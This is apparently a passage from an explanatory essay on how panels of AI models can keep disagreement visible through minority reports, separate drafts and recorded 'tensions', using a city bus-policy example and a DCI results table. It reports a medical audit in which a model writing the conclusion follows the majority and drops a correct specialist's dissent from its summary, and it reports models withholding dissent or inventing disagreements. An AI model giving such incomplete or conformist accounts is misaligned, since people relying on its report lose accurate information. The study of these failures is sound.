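Even an organiser who wants models to converge needs them to voice disagreement first. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* that discussion improved accuracy less when models withheld disagreement more often.

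The two views apply to different kinds of disagreement. If Q drops its objection to free buses because P corrects a cost figure, the panel has removed an error. If Q changes its position on priorities only because P and R agree, the city no longer sees an option it might have preferred.

The city still has to choose a policy, but the panel doesn't have to choose one for it. A compromise among residents settles a conflict between people who have to live with the result, but a compromise among three models doesn't, because the models don't ride the buses or pay the fares. So on a question of priorities, a clear account of the options is usually more useful than the models' agreement on one. The models' opening answers aren't a survey of residents, though, and may all omit a position that many residents hold.

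### Keeping several positions available

How participants interact may affect the variety of their answers more than the personas they are given. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied open-ended idea generation and attributed the loss of variety to the structure of the interaction, not to the personas. This fits the results for All-Agents Drafting, which made answers more varied by having every participant write an answer before reading the others'.

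There is also some evidence that using different models helps preserve disagreement. *Preserving Disagreement* gave each value perspective to a different model, which produced a large and significant reduction in artificial consensus in both of its policy scenarios. It also reports negative results for three designs based on the Delphi method, in which participants revise anonymous answers after seeing a summary of the group's views. Some of the models had only about 8 billion parameters and responded to counter-arguments in an all-or-nothing way, so larger models might do better.

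Prakash's system, DCI, records disagreements during the discussion. Four participants first give their views separately. One then focuses on defining the problem, one on finding new options, one on challenging assumptions and one on combining ideas. They label each contribution by type, such as a proposal, a challenge or a revision of their own view. A shared workspace lists the open disagreements, or "tensions", with the evidence on each side and what might resolve them. After at most two rounds by default, the system selects an option even if the participants still disagree. The output includes the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the decision.

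Prakash tested DCI on 45 tasks, including software design and policy analysis, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role. Another Gemini model scored the results from 1 to 10:

| | DCI | One model alone | Vote | Unstructured debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, all tasks | 8.24 | 8.84 | 8.78 | 7.75 |
| Quality, five tasks with competing valid positions | 8.15 | 8.87 | 8.68 | 8.24 |
| Outputs with a minority report | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
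| Average number of objections listed | 3.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Average tokens | 237,565 | 3,809 | 31,987 | 9,458 |

The system used about 62 times as many tokens as a single model and scored lower overall. It did best on five tasks that required combining information spread across several perspectives, scoring 9.56 to the single model's 9.25. On the tasks with competing valid positions, where recorded tensions should help most, it had the lowest score of the four methods in the table. There were only five such tasks, so this ranking could easily change.

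The 98% figure shows that models can reliably produce minority reports when the format requires them, but not that the reports preserved real disagreement. On routine tasks, the participants invented tensions about simple questions. A single model listed almost twice as many objections without any discussion. Prakash planned to run the system without its shared workspace but didn't complete that test, so the value of recording tensions is unknown. An organiser can get much of the same output with fewer resources by adding a list of unresolved disagreements to an ordinary panel.

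A **minority report** presents a position that the panel didn't adopt and the reasons for it. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case where one would have been useful. Three copies of GLM-4.6V, acting as specialists, interpreted a brain scan. The copy acting as radiologist correctly reported enlarged ventricles, while the other two described them as normal. The model that wrote the conclusion noted the disagreement and the relevance of imaging expertise, but still followed the majority. A doctor who read only the conclusion wouldn't have known that the specialists disagreed.

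In another case from the same audit, all three specialists gave the same wrong answer for the same reason. A minority report can't help in such a case, because there is no dissenting answer to report.

As with attached dissents, the organiser should check the independent answers as well as the final votes. The report should also keep the original facts and reasons, which later statements may have left out. For the bus panel, it could read: "Q first recommended more frequent buses, because it expected shorter waits to attract more passengers than lower fares. It changed its position after P and R agreed, without disputing this reason. The city should reconsider if its passenger survey supports Q's expectation." Software can copy Q's first answer from the stored record, but the explanation of Q's change is less certain and needs checking against the transcript.

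An organiser who has models take turns drafting already has several texts and can publish those that differ in substance. This keeps each proposal intact, including its order of priorities, whereas a minority report usually gives the losing side a few lines below the main text. Readers can also see how the drafts vary between runs.

The evidence for this method is indirect. The model families that wrote AI constitutions emphasised different themes, so drafts by different models are likely to offer real alternatives. *Argument Collapse* suggests that the drafts may still miss some of residents' views, because even models asked for diverse answers missed about half of the main human arguments. If the city wants the drafts to cover what residents think, it would need to include residents' own submissions.

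Readers may also assume that two drafts printed side by side had equal support. If P's text won eight of nine runs and Q's won one, the organiser should print those numbers with the drafts and state which model drafted in each run.
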